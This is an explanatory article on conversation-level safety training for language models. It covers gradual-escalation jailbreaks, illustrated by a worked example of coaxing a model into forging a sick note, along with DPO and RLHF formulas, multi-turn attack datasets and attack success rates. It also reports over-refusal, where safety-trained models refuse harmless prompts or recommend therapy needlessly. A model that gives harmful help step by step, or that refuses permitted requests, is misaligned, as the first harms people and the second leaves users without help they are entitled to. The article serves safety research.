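# Conversation-level rewards and preference data for safety post-training

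## Why safe single replies do not add up to a safe conversation

Conversation-level safety training teaches a language model to withhold harmful help over a whole conversation, and not only in one reply. It is part of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its initial training on a large body of text, and which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Most post-training for safety deals with single replies: developers take a request, compare or score possible replies to it, and adjust the model toward the better ones. People use the result in conversations, though, and a user can reach harmful help through a series of turns that each look innocent. (A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it.)

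Suppose a user wants a forged sick note for work. The user first asks what information a doctor's note normally contains, then why employers ask for one. In the third turn, the user asks for a blank sample, and the model writes it. In the fourth, the user asks for wording about a strained back and a week of rest. In the fifth, the user asks the model to add last week's dates and the name of a local doctor who has never examined the user, which would complete the forgery.

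A judge who sees each reply on its own will certainly pass four of the five, and quite possibly all of them. The first two are general knowledge. The third is a form that might appear in any staff handbook, and the fourth is the same form with some words filled in. Without the message that prompted it, even the fifth is just a short medical note with a name and dates. A judge who reads the history, meaning everything said in the conversation before the reply in question, will object to the fifth. It is much less clear whether the model should have stopped sooner, since plenty of people want a sample sick note for honest reasons.

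Researchers use the term "gradual escalation" for moving a conversation step by step from harmless questions to a harmful request. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence that monitors conversations as they happen, argues that a partly helpful reply, judged on its own, rarely amounts to a complete safety violation but can show that the conversation is drifting toward one.

The effect is large in tests. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compared harmful goals stated in full in a single message with the same goals pursued over a conversation, where a second language model played the user and followed a plan of about four steps on average. The harm score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 9.85% for single messages to 86.36% for conversations. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B rose from 0.76% to 42.42%. OpenAI's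 GPT-5-mini rose from zero to 14.39%, so even its perfect record on single messages was a poor guide to its conversations. The gap may well be narrower for harmful requests in general, because Guo and colleagues kept only goals that break naturally into at least three stages.

OpenAI has described a related weakness in ChatGPT when nobody was trying to trick the model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI later trained the model to consider earlier warning signs when interpreting a request. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context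 in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

### What training on single replies does

The classic recipe for post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference pairs (two outputs, one marked better) and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and a reply and returns a higher number for replies people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones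 more likely. In a pair for safety training, the better output is typically a refusal or a safe partial answer, and the worse one is harmful help.

To get from pairs to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of reply $y$ to request $x$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

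where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting copy of the model, the reference model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it the model would wander off to odd replies on which the reward model's scores mean little.

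Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the penalized problem: its best solution gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a term $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

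$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies answer the same $x$, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the language model. Let $s(y)$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a reply is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under the reference model:

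$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the other, the loss, averaged over all pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for every reply and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. $Z(x)$ cancels only when both replies are to the same $x$. Two conversations that diverge at the second turn have different histories from then on, so DPO losses for several turns take extra work.

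Ordinary post-training can take conversations into account, since the $x$ in these formulas can be a long history. According to Lambert, annotators normally give a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, and when they do judge every reply, the conversation continues from the one they chose. Developers can also cut a long conversation into many training prompts, one for each reply. But the standard setup leaves out the consequences of the model's reply. As Lambert puts it, the completion does not define the next prompt, and one prompt with one completion is a whole episode.

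In the sick note example, an annotator comparing two replies at the third turn might see a helpful sample form and a refusal, and would reasonably mark the form as better. A thousand such labels can each be correct for its own turn and still train a model that goes along with the whole sequence of requests.

### The conversation as a sequence of states and actions

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary for choices with later consequences, and Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of work on longer interactions, apply it to conversations. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the model's reply. The state is the history that the model has in front of it,

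$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t),$$

and the action is the reply. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability given the history. A complete conversation is a trajectory.

The model does not control the user, whose next message depends on the model's last reply and on aims the model can only infer. A user who gets a refusal may give up, rephrase, explain an honest purpose, or try another way to reach the same goal. The model's replies also become part of the next state, so the blank form from turn three is in the history when the request in turn four arrives. The model therefore influences which situations it will later have to respond to, and once training changes the model, it will encounter a different mix of histories from the one in its training data.

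A static replay test sends the same user messages whatever the model answers, so a good refusal at turn two has no effect on the message at turn three. An adaptive test changes the messages in response to the model, so only it can show what happens after the model does something the script was not written to handle.

### Trajectory risk

With states and actions in place, it is easy to say what a safe conversation would mean in numbers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define the trajectory risk of a model as the expected number of unsafe replies over $T$ turns:

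$$\mathcal{R}_T(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr\big[a_t \text{ is unsafe given } h_t\big].$$

The probabilities are averages over the histories that this model reaches with this kind of user. If the chances of an unsafe reply at five turns are 0, 0, 1%, 4% and 30%, the trajectory risk is 0.35. It can range from 0 to $T$.

Most experiments instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a test conversation obtains harmful help. If a single unsafe reply counts as success, the attack success rate cannot exceed the trajectory risk, but it can be far lower. A model that gives five unsafe replies in 10% of its conversations and none in the rest has a trajectory risk of 0.5 and an attack success rate of 10%. A model that gives exactly one unsafe reply in 50% of its conversations and none in the rest has the same trajectory risk, but its attack success rate is 50%.

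Under this definition, whether a reply is safe depends only on the conversation up to that point, so the sample form at turn three counts as safe even in the conversation that ends in a forgery. Trajectory risk counts the harmful replies but does not identify the earlier replies that made them possible.

Li and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that a good score on single replies does not, by itself, guarantee anything about trajectory risk. Two models can have the same preference loss while their trajectory risks differ by $T$, the largest possible difference. A training set contains finitely many prompts, so some opening message is longer than all of them. Every later history in that conversation contains the opening message, so none of those histories is a training prompt. Take two models that behave identically on all the training prompts. Their losses are equal because the loss depends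 only on behavior on those prompts. On all other prompts, suppose one model always replies safely and the other always replies unsafely. In the conversation that starts with the long message, the first has trajectory risk 0 and the second has $T$.

The proposition shows that a low loss is no evidence about conversations without an added assumption about how behaviour carries over. It does not show that training on single replies must fail. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce the second model, which behaves perfectly on everything in its training set and harmfully everywhere else, because real networks carry over a good deal from requests they have seen to ones they have not. Li and colleagues themselves go on to train on single replies alone and report fewer successful attacks. Training on whole conversations also covers only finitely many histories, so the same argument applies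 to it, and the case for it has to be that it better covers the histories that matter.

The proposition also covers what happens within a reply. DPO compares the probabilities of complete replies, so a model can make a harmful reply less likely just by making its first word less likely. This can widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply without limit. But if a reply does begin with that word, the harmful continuation is just as likely as it was before training.

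### How small chances add up

A model with a low chance of failure at every turn can still be likely to fail at least once in a long conversation. If the chance is 2% at every turn, the probability of getting through ten turns without a failure is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. That chance rises to about 33% over twenty turns and about 64% over fifty.

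This calculation assumes, as Li and colleagues state in their version of the argument, that a model that has not yet failed still has at least a 2% chance of failing at each turn. An average of 2% per turn is not enough. If two conversations in a hundred go wrong at every turn and the other ninety-eight never do, the average is 2% at each turn, but the chance that a conversation contains at least one failure is also 2%, however long it runs. Real conversations presumably fall somewhere between this case and the one the calculation assumes. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, treats two things as open empirical questions: how the hazard rate (the chance of a first failure at a given turn) changes as a conversation goes on, and whether training can push failures toward later turns.

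The failure rate per turn is likely to climb under gradual escalation, and measurements by Guo and colleagues allow a rough check. If each turn carried the same risk as a single direct request, ten turns (more than twice the length of their average plan) would raise the overall failure rate from 0.76% to about 7% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.85% to about 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. The measured scores were 42% and 86%, so extra chances to fail do not seem to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from the conversation history, in which each request is milder than the full goal and follows naturally from the model's earlier replies.

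### Four choices for anyone who trains on conversations

To move from replies to conversations, developers must first decide what to compare. They can still compare two replies to the same history but choose more dangerous histories. They can continue the conversation from each of the two replies to its end and compare the outcomes, which makes a branch pair. Or they can compare two complete conversations that may share only the user's goal. Longer units show more of the consequences, but they also mix good and bad replies under one label.

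A last-turn reward scores only the final reply, given the preceding conversation, while a conversation-level reward scores the whole conversation. The two can disagree when a model gives harmful help at turn four and refuses at turn five. Averaging over turns counts every reply, but nine harmless replies dilute one disastrous one. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns, scores every reply from 1 to 10 and uses the lowest as the dialogue's score, on the grounds that one compromised reply can undermine the rest of the dialogue.

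The choice of how to optimize on the score depends partly on how much compute and complexity each method involves. DPO and related methods learn from a fixed collection of pairs, which is stable and takes little compute, but the histories in the collection come from whichever model produced them. Reinforcement learning uses rollouts, which are conversations the model itself generates during training with a real, scripted or simulated user. Unless the user follows a fixed script, the user reacts to the model's replies and the model has to continue from there. However, the training run is more complicated, and it depends on how realistic the user is.

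The hardest choice may be which turn to blame, because a bad score for a whole conversation doesn't show where the model went wrong. Dividing that score among the turns is the problem of credit assignment. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), by He and colleagues, separates direct-harm turns, in which the model gives the harmful help, from latent-risk turns, which come earlier and look harmless but which the later harm depends on. In the forged sick note example, the fifth turn is the direct harm, and the third and fourth are latent risks. If a developer penalizes only the fifth turn, the model will still prepare everything except the name and the dates. Training the model to refuse at the third turn would make it also turn away an office manager who needs a sample for the staff handbook.

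## Building the comparisons: replies, branches and whole conversations

Whether a developer compares replies, branches or whole conversations determines what a label can mean and how many labels the developer can afford.

### Three units of comparison

In a reply pair, both replies answer the same conversation history. At the fifth turn of the sick note conversation, for example, one reply adds the dates and the doctor's name, and the other declines and explains how to get a real note. The label marks which reply is better at that point. Nothing earlier in the conversation can explain the label, because both replies share that history. The pair also requires only two replies and one judgement. But the annotator does not see later turns, so at the third turn they will favour the reply that provides the blank form.

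With a branch pair, the ending decides. At the third turn, the model might write the blank form in one branch and ask what the note is for in the other. If the form leads to a forgery and the question does not, the question gets the better label, even though the form looked more helpful at the time. What the developer really wants to know is the expected final score $G$ after each reply,

$$Q(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G \mid h_t, a_t\,],$$

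averaged over all the ways in which the user and the model might carry on. A single continuation is one draw from that distribution, and chance can easily reverse the order. Suppose the conversation ends in harm 60% of the time after the form and 30% of the time after the question. With one continuation each, the question looks better in 42% of pairs, the form looks better in 12%, and the rest are ties. More than a fifth of the usable labels are therefore wrong.

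Averaging over several continuations reduces the error but requires the model to generate more replies. For a five-turn conversation, building reply pairs at every turn takes ten replies from the model. Building branch pairs with one continuation per branch takes thirty, and something has to play the user, usually another language model. The label then also depends on how the simulated user behaves. If it gives up as soon as the model asks a question, the label will make asking look safer than it is.

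Whole-conversation pairs need no branching. A developer can take two conversations about the same goal, perhaps from existing logs, and mark the one with the better outcome. But the user's messages also differ between the two. For example, one user asks for the doctor's name outright, while the other loses interest after seeing the blank form. The model may have behaved identically until the second user left, yet one conversation counts as harmful and the other as safe. Within the harmful conversation, the label also penalizes the good replies along with the bad ones. Suitable pairs can also be scarce, because a goal yields one only if the model fails in some conversations and not in others. If 2% of conversations end in harm, a developer who generates eight per goal will find a failure for only about 15% of the goals.

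Comparing single replies instead of whole dialogues can produce many more preference pairs. In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on games such as Taboo and Wordle, in which a program can determine who won. Pairing won games with lost or aborted ones that started from the same position gave 10,123 whole-dialogue pairs, while pairing single replies that followed the same history gave 87,626. The ratio varied a lot between games. Plain Wordle gave 285 dialogue pairs and 13,788 reply pairs, while a game about picking out a described object gave 1,712 and 2,056.

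The extra data helped little. Horst and colleagues started DPO from an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on won games. That model scored 40.1 on new rounds of familiar games, but dropped to 32.3 after training on whole-dialogue pairs and to 33.3 after training on turn pairs. Training on turn pairs also gave scores one to five points higher than training on whole-dialogue pairs on unfamiliar games and with a 70-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence for using turn pairs, because the two datasets also differed in size and both left the models worse than the fine-tuning had.

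The turn pairs in this experiment differed somewhat from ordinary reply pairs because the outcome of the game, rather than a judgement of the reply, determined which turn was labelled better. Horst and colleagues assumed that every turn in a won game was good, and they list this as a limitation. A similar assumption would be risky in safety data because a final refusal may come too late.

### Many turns, one reply at a time: the HH-RLHF data

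Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection of conversations ("HH" for helpful and harmless) is a standard source of preference data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models of 52 billion parameters. At every turn the worker chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A conversation typically contained about four such comparisons.

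Each comparison became a separate training item, made up of the conversation up to that point and two candidate replies. A four-turn chat therefore gives four reply pairs, and nobody judges the chat as a whole. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes each item as a prompt and a pair of responses.

The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. The workers, whom Anthropic hired through two online platforms, used their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

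For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two replies, which then became part of the history. By the third turn, the model had already given two replies that workers had picked as the more harmful option. This produces many histories in which things are going wrong, which a developer worried about gradual escalation needs, but few good replies to them. The better reply in a pair might be only slightly less harmful than the other, and Bai and colleagues concluded that their models had no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests beyond the first turn.

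Early versions of the trained models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the user out of it. They advised others to continue the conversation from the better reply. That would fix the shortage of good replies, but the conversations would then seldom go seriously wrong. More recent datasets mostly avoid this dilemma by letting the conversation go wrong and then having a language model write the missing good reply.

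### How researchers build pairs from failed conversations

Developers usually start with a list of harmful goals. An attacking model pursues each goal over several turns with a target model, and a language model acting as judge looks for the reply that gives harmful help. Another model then writes a safe reply to the same history. Developers can use the safe and harmful replies as a reply pair, or train the model to imitate only the safe one. Although these datasets contain whole conversations, most of them compare or correct only one reply in each.

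SafeMTData, which Ren and colleagues released in 2024, is an early, small example with 1,680 safe dialogues of about five turns each. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the dialogues unchanged for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. For DPO, they added harmful answers to the same requests as the rejected replies. They then tested the models with ActorAttack, an automated attack from the team behind SafeMTData. Its success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% to 19.5% with SFT and to 17.5% with DPO. SFT worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the rate from 76% to 21%, while DPO cut it only to 38%.

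In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built XGuard-Train, a dataset of 30,695 conversations averaging 5.1 turns. They sampled 10,000 harmful requests from an existing collection and had a model draft two to five attack plans for each. Another model carried out the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if a reply scored 5. When an attack succeeded, a model replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that had to explain the problem and fit naturally into the conversation. The earlier replies stayed the same, including any that had helped to prepare the harm. If the training loss covers those replies too, the model learns to imitate them.

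Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets: general instruction data alone, that data plus SafeMTData, and that data plus 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. Their own attack, X-Teaming, succeeded 80.5% of the time against the first model, 49.1% against the second and 22.6% against the third. ActorAttack succeeded 44.0%, 8.9% and 18.9% of the time, respectively. Each attack succeeded least often against the model trained on safety data from the attack's own developers. When X-Teaming was allowed more plans and longer conversations, it succeeded 93.7% of the time against the model trained on SafeMTData and 52.2% against the one trained on XGuard-Train.

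The largest reported improvement came from training on Red Queen Guard, a set of 11,200 preference pairs. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 conversation scripts with a model's help and combined each with 1,400 harmful actions to make 56,000 conversations. From those in which a model had given harmful help, they sampled 20 for each script in each of 14 harm categories. They used the harmful reply as the rejected one and had Llama-3.1-405B write the preferred one. After DPO on these pairs, the attack success rate fell from 19.8% to 1.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 37.9% to 1.3% for the 70B version and from 50.2% to 0.1% for the 405B version. Scores on a knowledge and reasoning benchmark hardly changed.

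These rates come from 5,539 of the same 56,000 conversations. Jiang and colleagues kept the training and test conversations separate, but the same 40 scripts appear in both sets, each of them 280 times in the training pairs. If the split was random, each harmful action also appears in those pairs about eight times on average, inside other scripts. A model could therefore reach 1% by learning to recognize the scripts. Lu and colleagues ran Red Queen conversations against models trained only on data derived from SafeMTData. With DPO, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 25% to 5%. So some protection carries over between datasets, and these conversations may also be fairly easy to defend against.

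Jiang and colleagues also tried mixing their pairs with 11,500 from HH-RLHF, and the 70B model's attack success rate stayed at 26%. They suspect that the crowdworkers' subjective choices gave an inconsistent signal, and that the two datasets conflict. That seems plausible given the 63% agreement, but it is hard to tell which explanation is right without a run on the HH-RLHF pairs alone.

### Pairs from earlier in the conversation

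All of these datasets correct the model at the point where it gives harmful help. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also targets the turns that lead up to it. Its attacker searches a tree in which each node is a conversation so far and each branch is a different next message from the user. The search plays many conversations to their end and returns more often to nodes that have led to harm. For each node, it counts the visits, $N$, and how many of them ended in harmful help, $Q$. The ratio $Q/N$ estimates how dangerous the node is. If the search passed through the blank form 20 times and 12 of those conversations ended in a forgery, the ratio would be 0.6.

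The training pairs come from two places. At the end of each successful attack, the harmful reply is rejected and a safer, model-written version is preferred. At earlier nodes with a ratio above a threshold, the original reply is rejected, even if it looks harmless, and a model's more careful rewrite is preferred. Yan and colleagues give the threshold as 5, which cannot be right because the ratio never exceeds 1, so it is unclear how dangerous a node had to be to qualify.

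Unlike a branch pair, an early pair of this sort has outcomes for only one of its two replies. The search has continued the conversation to many endings from the rejected reply but never from the safer rewrite, so there is no evidence that the rewrite would have prevented anything. The ratio is also specific to the attacker. Because the search keeps returning to approaches that work, 0.6 may be far above the rate at which ordinary people who ask for a blank form go on to forge a note.

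The results are good, though the early pairs helped more in some tests than in others. Yan and colleagues generated the data with Llama-3-8B as the target and tested on a separate set of harmful goals. The success rate of their own attack on that model fell from 36% to 3.5% with standard DPO and to 1.5% with the early pairs included. The reported rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test goals, so the difference between 3.5% and 1.5% is probably seven successes versus three. With Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 78.5% of the time before training, 54.5% after standard DPO and 47.5% with the early pairs. The early pairs helped most clearly against ActorAttack on the same model, where the success rate was 38.5% with standard DPO and 14.5% with the early pairs.

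Yan and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of mathematics, knowledge and science, on which scores barely changed, and with a general chat benchmark, on which Llama-3-8B fell from 7.14 to 6.71. None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Early pairs are the most likely to cause such refusals, because Yan and colleagues, like Rahman and colleagues, tell the model that writes the safe replies what the attacker is after. This makes little difference at the last turn, where the request itself usually reveals the aim. But at the third turn of the sick note conversation, the model writing the reply has been told about the forgery, so it responds warily to a user who has only asked for a sample. The model in training is never shown the aim, so the pair teaches it to be suspicious of people who ask for sample forms.

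### The harmless half of the data

A dataset of only conversations that went wrong teaches the model to refuse and gives it no reason to stop. Lu and colleagues measured the effect with four tests of harmless prompts, many of which mention something sensitive. They give the example of models wrongly refusing to explain how meth harms the body. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, and X-Boundary is their extension of it.

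| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO | Circuit breaking | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (ActorAttack) | 58.5 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Harmless prompts refused: XSTest | 6.8 | 27.2 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused: OKTest | 9.0 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused: OR-Bench | 8.0 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused: PHTest | 13.7 | 57.3 | 41.0 | 52.0 | 28.7 |

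After DPO the model refused two to three times as many harmless prompts as before, and after SFT about three to five times as many. Some of the drop in successful attacks must come from the model refusing more prompts in general. Lu and colleagues call attack success rates unreliable when over-refusal is this high.

X-Boundary adds training examples that are safe to answer but lie close to the boundary between safe and harmful requests. It trains the model to keep its usual representations of these examples and to separate them from those of refused requests. Needless refusals on XSTest fell from 23.6% with circuit breaking to 8.4% with X-Boundary, while ActorAttack's success rate stayed the same. X-Boundary introduces both the examples and an extra loss term at once, so these results don't show how much the examples would help on their own.

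Adding any kind of harmless data is a weaker remedy. Bai and colleagues reduced their models' tendency to recommend therapy by including more prompts from the helpfulness data, and Rahman and colleagues mixed general instruction data into their training. Such data changes the overall balance between helping and refusing. But it differs from the harmful conversations in many ways besides being harmless, and the model can learn to refuse based on any of those differences.

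Suppose a training set contains 5,000 harmful five-turn conversations that end in a refusal and 5,000 harmless one-turn requests that get an answer. The rule "refuse from the fifth turn on" fits this set, and a model can follow it without learning to recognize harmful requests. Adding 5,000 harmless five-turn conversations that end in a helpful answer makes the rule wrong for half of the long conversations, so the model has to learn a better one. Style can cause the same problem. Attacking models tend to write fluent, courteous messages, often beginning with a profession and a purpose. If nobody else in the training data writes like that, the model may learn to distrust harmless users, such as nurses or novelists, who introduce themselves.

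The best harmless match for a harmful conversation probably shares most of its turns. An office manager could go through the same first four turns as the forger, then ask for a version with empty fields for the staff handbook. The two conversations have the same length, tone and blank form in the history, and differ only in the last request. For DPO, the harmless version needs its own pair, with the helpful answer preferred and an unnecessary refusal rejected. Without such pairs, every pair in the dataset pushes the model toward refusal.

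Matching also matters at earlier turns, but it is harder there. When the reply being compared is the form itself, the forger and the office manager have typed the same words, so no amount of matched data can teach the model to tell them apart. The developer has to choose one reply for both, because labeling the wary reply as better in one conversation and the helpful reply as better in the other just adds noise.

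### Checks on a finished dataset

Counting refusals among the preferred replies takes a few minutes and catches the worst problems. In Red Queen Guard, the preferred reply in all 11,200 pairs is the safe alternative to harmful help, so the set by itself contains no example of a long conversation in which the model should simply help. The share of refusals at each turn and for each length of conversation is more informative than the overall share, because a set can look balanced overall even when nearly all of its refusals are in long conversations and nearly all of its helpful answers are in short ones.

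A small classifier can test for shortcuts more generally. It uses only surface features, such as the number of turns, the length of the messages and whether the user mentions a job, to predict whether the preferred reply is a refusal. If it does much better than chance, the language model can exploit the same features. A second classifier can predict which of the two replies the dataset prefers without seeing the history. If it is nearly always right, perhaps because every preferred reply opens with the same apology, the model can learn to favor the preferred replies while largely ignoring the conversation. This is a particular danger with DPO, because changes to the first few words alone can greatly reduce the loss.

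People need to check the labels because judges can make systematic errors. When Jiang and colleagues compared four existing judges with human labels on 100 replies, agreement ranged from 33% to 71%. The judges mostly erred by labelling harmful replies safe, apparently because the models had attached warnings to them. A new set of instructions for the judge raised agreement to 96%. For MUSE, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 88.8% of 500 replies, so roughly one label in nine may be wrong. Pairs from earlier turns need a different test, in which annotators see only the history up to that turn and say which reply they would want. If they mostly choose the reply the dataset rejects, the safe replies probably depend on knowing how the conversation ends.

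Duplicates between training and test data are the most common cause of inflated results. Removing identical conversations is not enough, as the Red Queen scripts show. Splitting by harmful goal and by script is safer, because it keeps all conversations derived from the same goal or script on one side. A search tree also has to stay on one side, because its conversations share their opening turns. Different datasets can overlap too. Red Queen and MUSE both took harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public collection, so neither is a fully independent test for the other. Comparing the topics of the two sides with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, will find many of the remaining near-copies. The test should also include attacks other than the one that generated the training data, because SafeMTData performed very differently against ActorAttack and X-Teaming.

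## Turning a whole conversation into a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a number for every conversation, not just a label for each preference pair. Developers usually start with scores for single replies, mostly from a language model acting as judge, and then have to decide how to combine five or ten of them into one.

### Four ways to get one number

Let $z_t$ be the harm score of the reply at turn $t$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for seriously harmful. A reward should be higher for a better conversation, so the final score $G$ takes a minus sign. The sum over turns, the worst turn and the last turn give

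$$G_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad G_{\text{worst}} = -\max_t z_t, \qquad G_{\text{last}} = -z_T.$$

The fourth way is to have a judge $J$ read the whole conversation and return one verdict, $G_{\text{whole}} = J(u_1, a_1, \dots, u_T, a_T)$, without scoring individual turns.

Suppose that in conversation A, the model's replies raise no concerns until the last turn, when it completes a forged sick note. In B, every reply is a little too accommodating. In C, the model writes the forgery at turn three, answers another question, and then refuses the final request.

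| Conversation | Harm scores | Sum | Worst turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Summing the turn scores ranks C as the safest conversation and B as the least safe, even though no reply in B is seriously harmful. Scoring by the worst turn ranks B as clearly the safest, with A and C tied. Scoring by the last turn rates C as perfect, although the user has had the forgery since turn three.

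The sum suits harms that add up, such as repeated insults. If each $z_t$ is the probability that a reply is unsafe, the sum is also the trajectory risk from the first section. But the sum grows with the length of the conversation, so a model trained on it can improve its score by making users give up and leave. For example, sixteen almost harmless replies at 0.1 each total 1.6, which is worse than any of the three conversations above.

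Scoring a conversation by its worst turn catches a single disastrous reply, however long the conversation is. But after that reply, nothing the model does can improve the score, and further harmful help of the same severity doesn't lower it. Training on this score therefore gives the model little reason to recover from a mistake.

A judge that scores the whole conversation can use information that is lost when each reply is scored by itself. Five replies that each score 0.3 could be five clumsy answers or five parts of one forgery, and any formula that combines only those scores would give both conversations the same reward.

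A developer can also score the whole conversation at several points, derive a reward for each turn from those scores, and add the rewards up. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) does roughly this in a system that chooses among candidate replies at run time and does not train the model. The system scores the conversation before and after each turn and uses the difference as that turn's reward. If the rewards are added without discounting later turns, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the final score minus the starting score.

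For harm, Chen and colleagues took the rewards from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and added them up over five turns. They tested 100 opening messages, with a language model playing the user. Choosing replies by looking ahead gave better totals than choosing the reply with the best immediate score. A reply's immediate score is thus a poor measure of its effect on the conversation, at least in simulation.

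The last-turn reward can work well if the harmful request always comes last, though it looks like the weakest of the four. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train models that write down a decision to comply or refuse before each reply. Their harmful training conversations follow fixed scripts that lead up to the harmful request. In one version of the reward, a judge reads the history and the final reply, then gives 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't. In a harmless conversation, only a helpful reply gets a 1.

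Ma and colleagues argue that rewards for every turn would mostly reflect the easy early turns. When they spread the final reward over all the turns, the model became less safe, but it also refused needlessly less often than in any other variation they tried. This variation still bases the reward only on the outcome, so it does not test what would happen if a judge scored each turn separately.

### What the reward model has to read

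A reward model needs the history to catch replies like the fifth one in the sick note conversation. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes CSRM, a reward model that takes the history, the last reply and a written safety policy as input. It scores only the last reply, from 0 to 1.

The policy is a list of categories, each with a description of what it forbids. To teach CSRM degrees of harm, Jiang and colleagues compared the same reply in the same conversation under a strict and a lenient version of a category. For example, the strict version might forbid any imitation of a medical document, and the lenient one only completed forgeries. The blank form from the sick note conversation should get a lower safety score under the strict version. The printed loss function has the two versions reversed, presumably by mistake. The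 researchers kept a pair of versions only if a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that the stricter one caught more than 95% of what the lenient one caught.

CSRM was designed to give calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of all replies scored 0.8 really are safe. Many safety classifiers give scores that are almost all near 0 or 1. If eight attempts at a delicate answer all score 0.02, reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring the best one, and a flat refusal may be the only reply that scores well. On CoSApien, a test with unusual safety policies, CSRM had a calibration error of 0.076, compared with 0.169 for Llama Guard 3.

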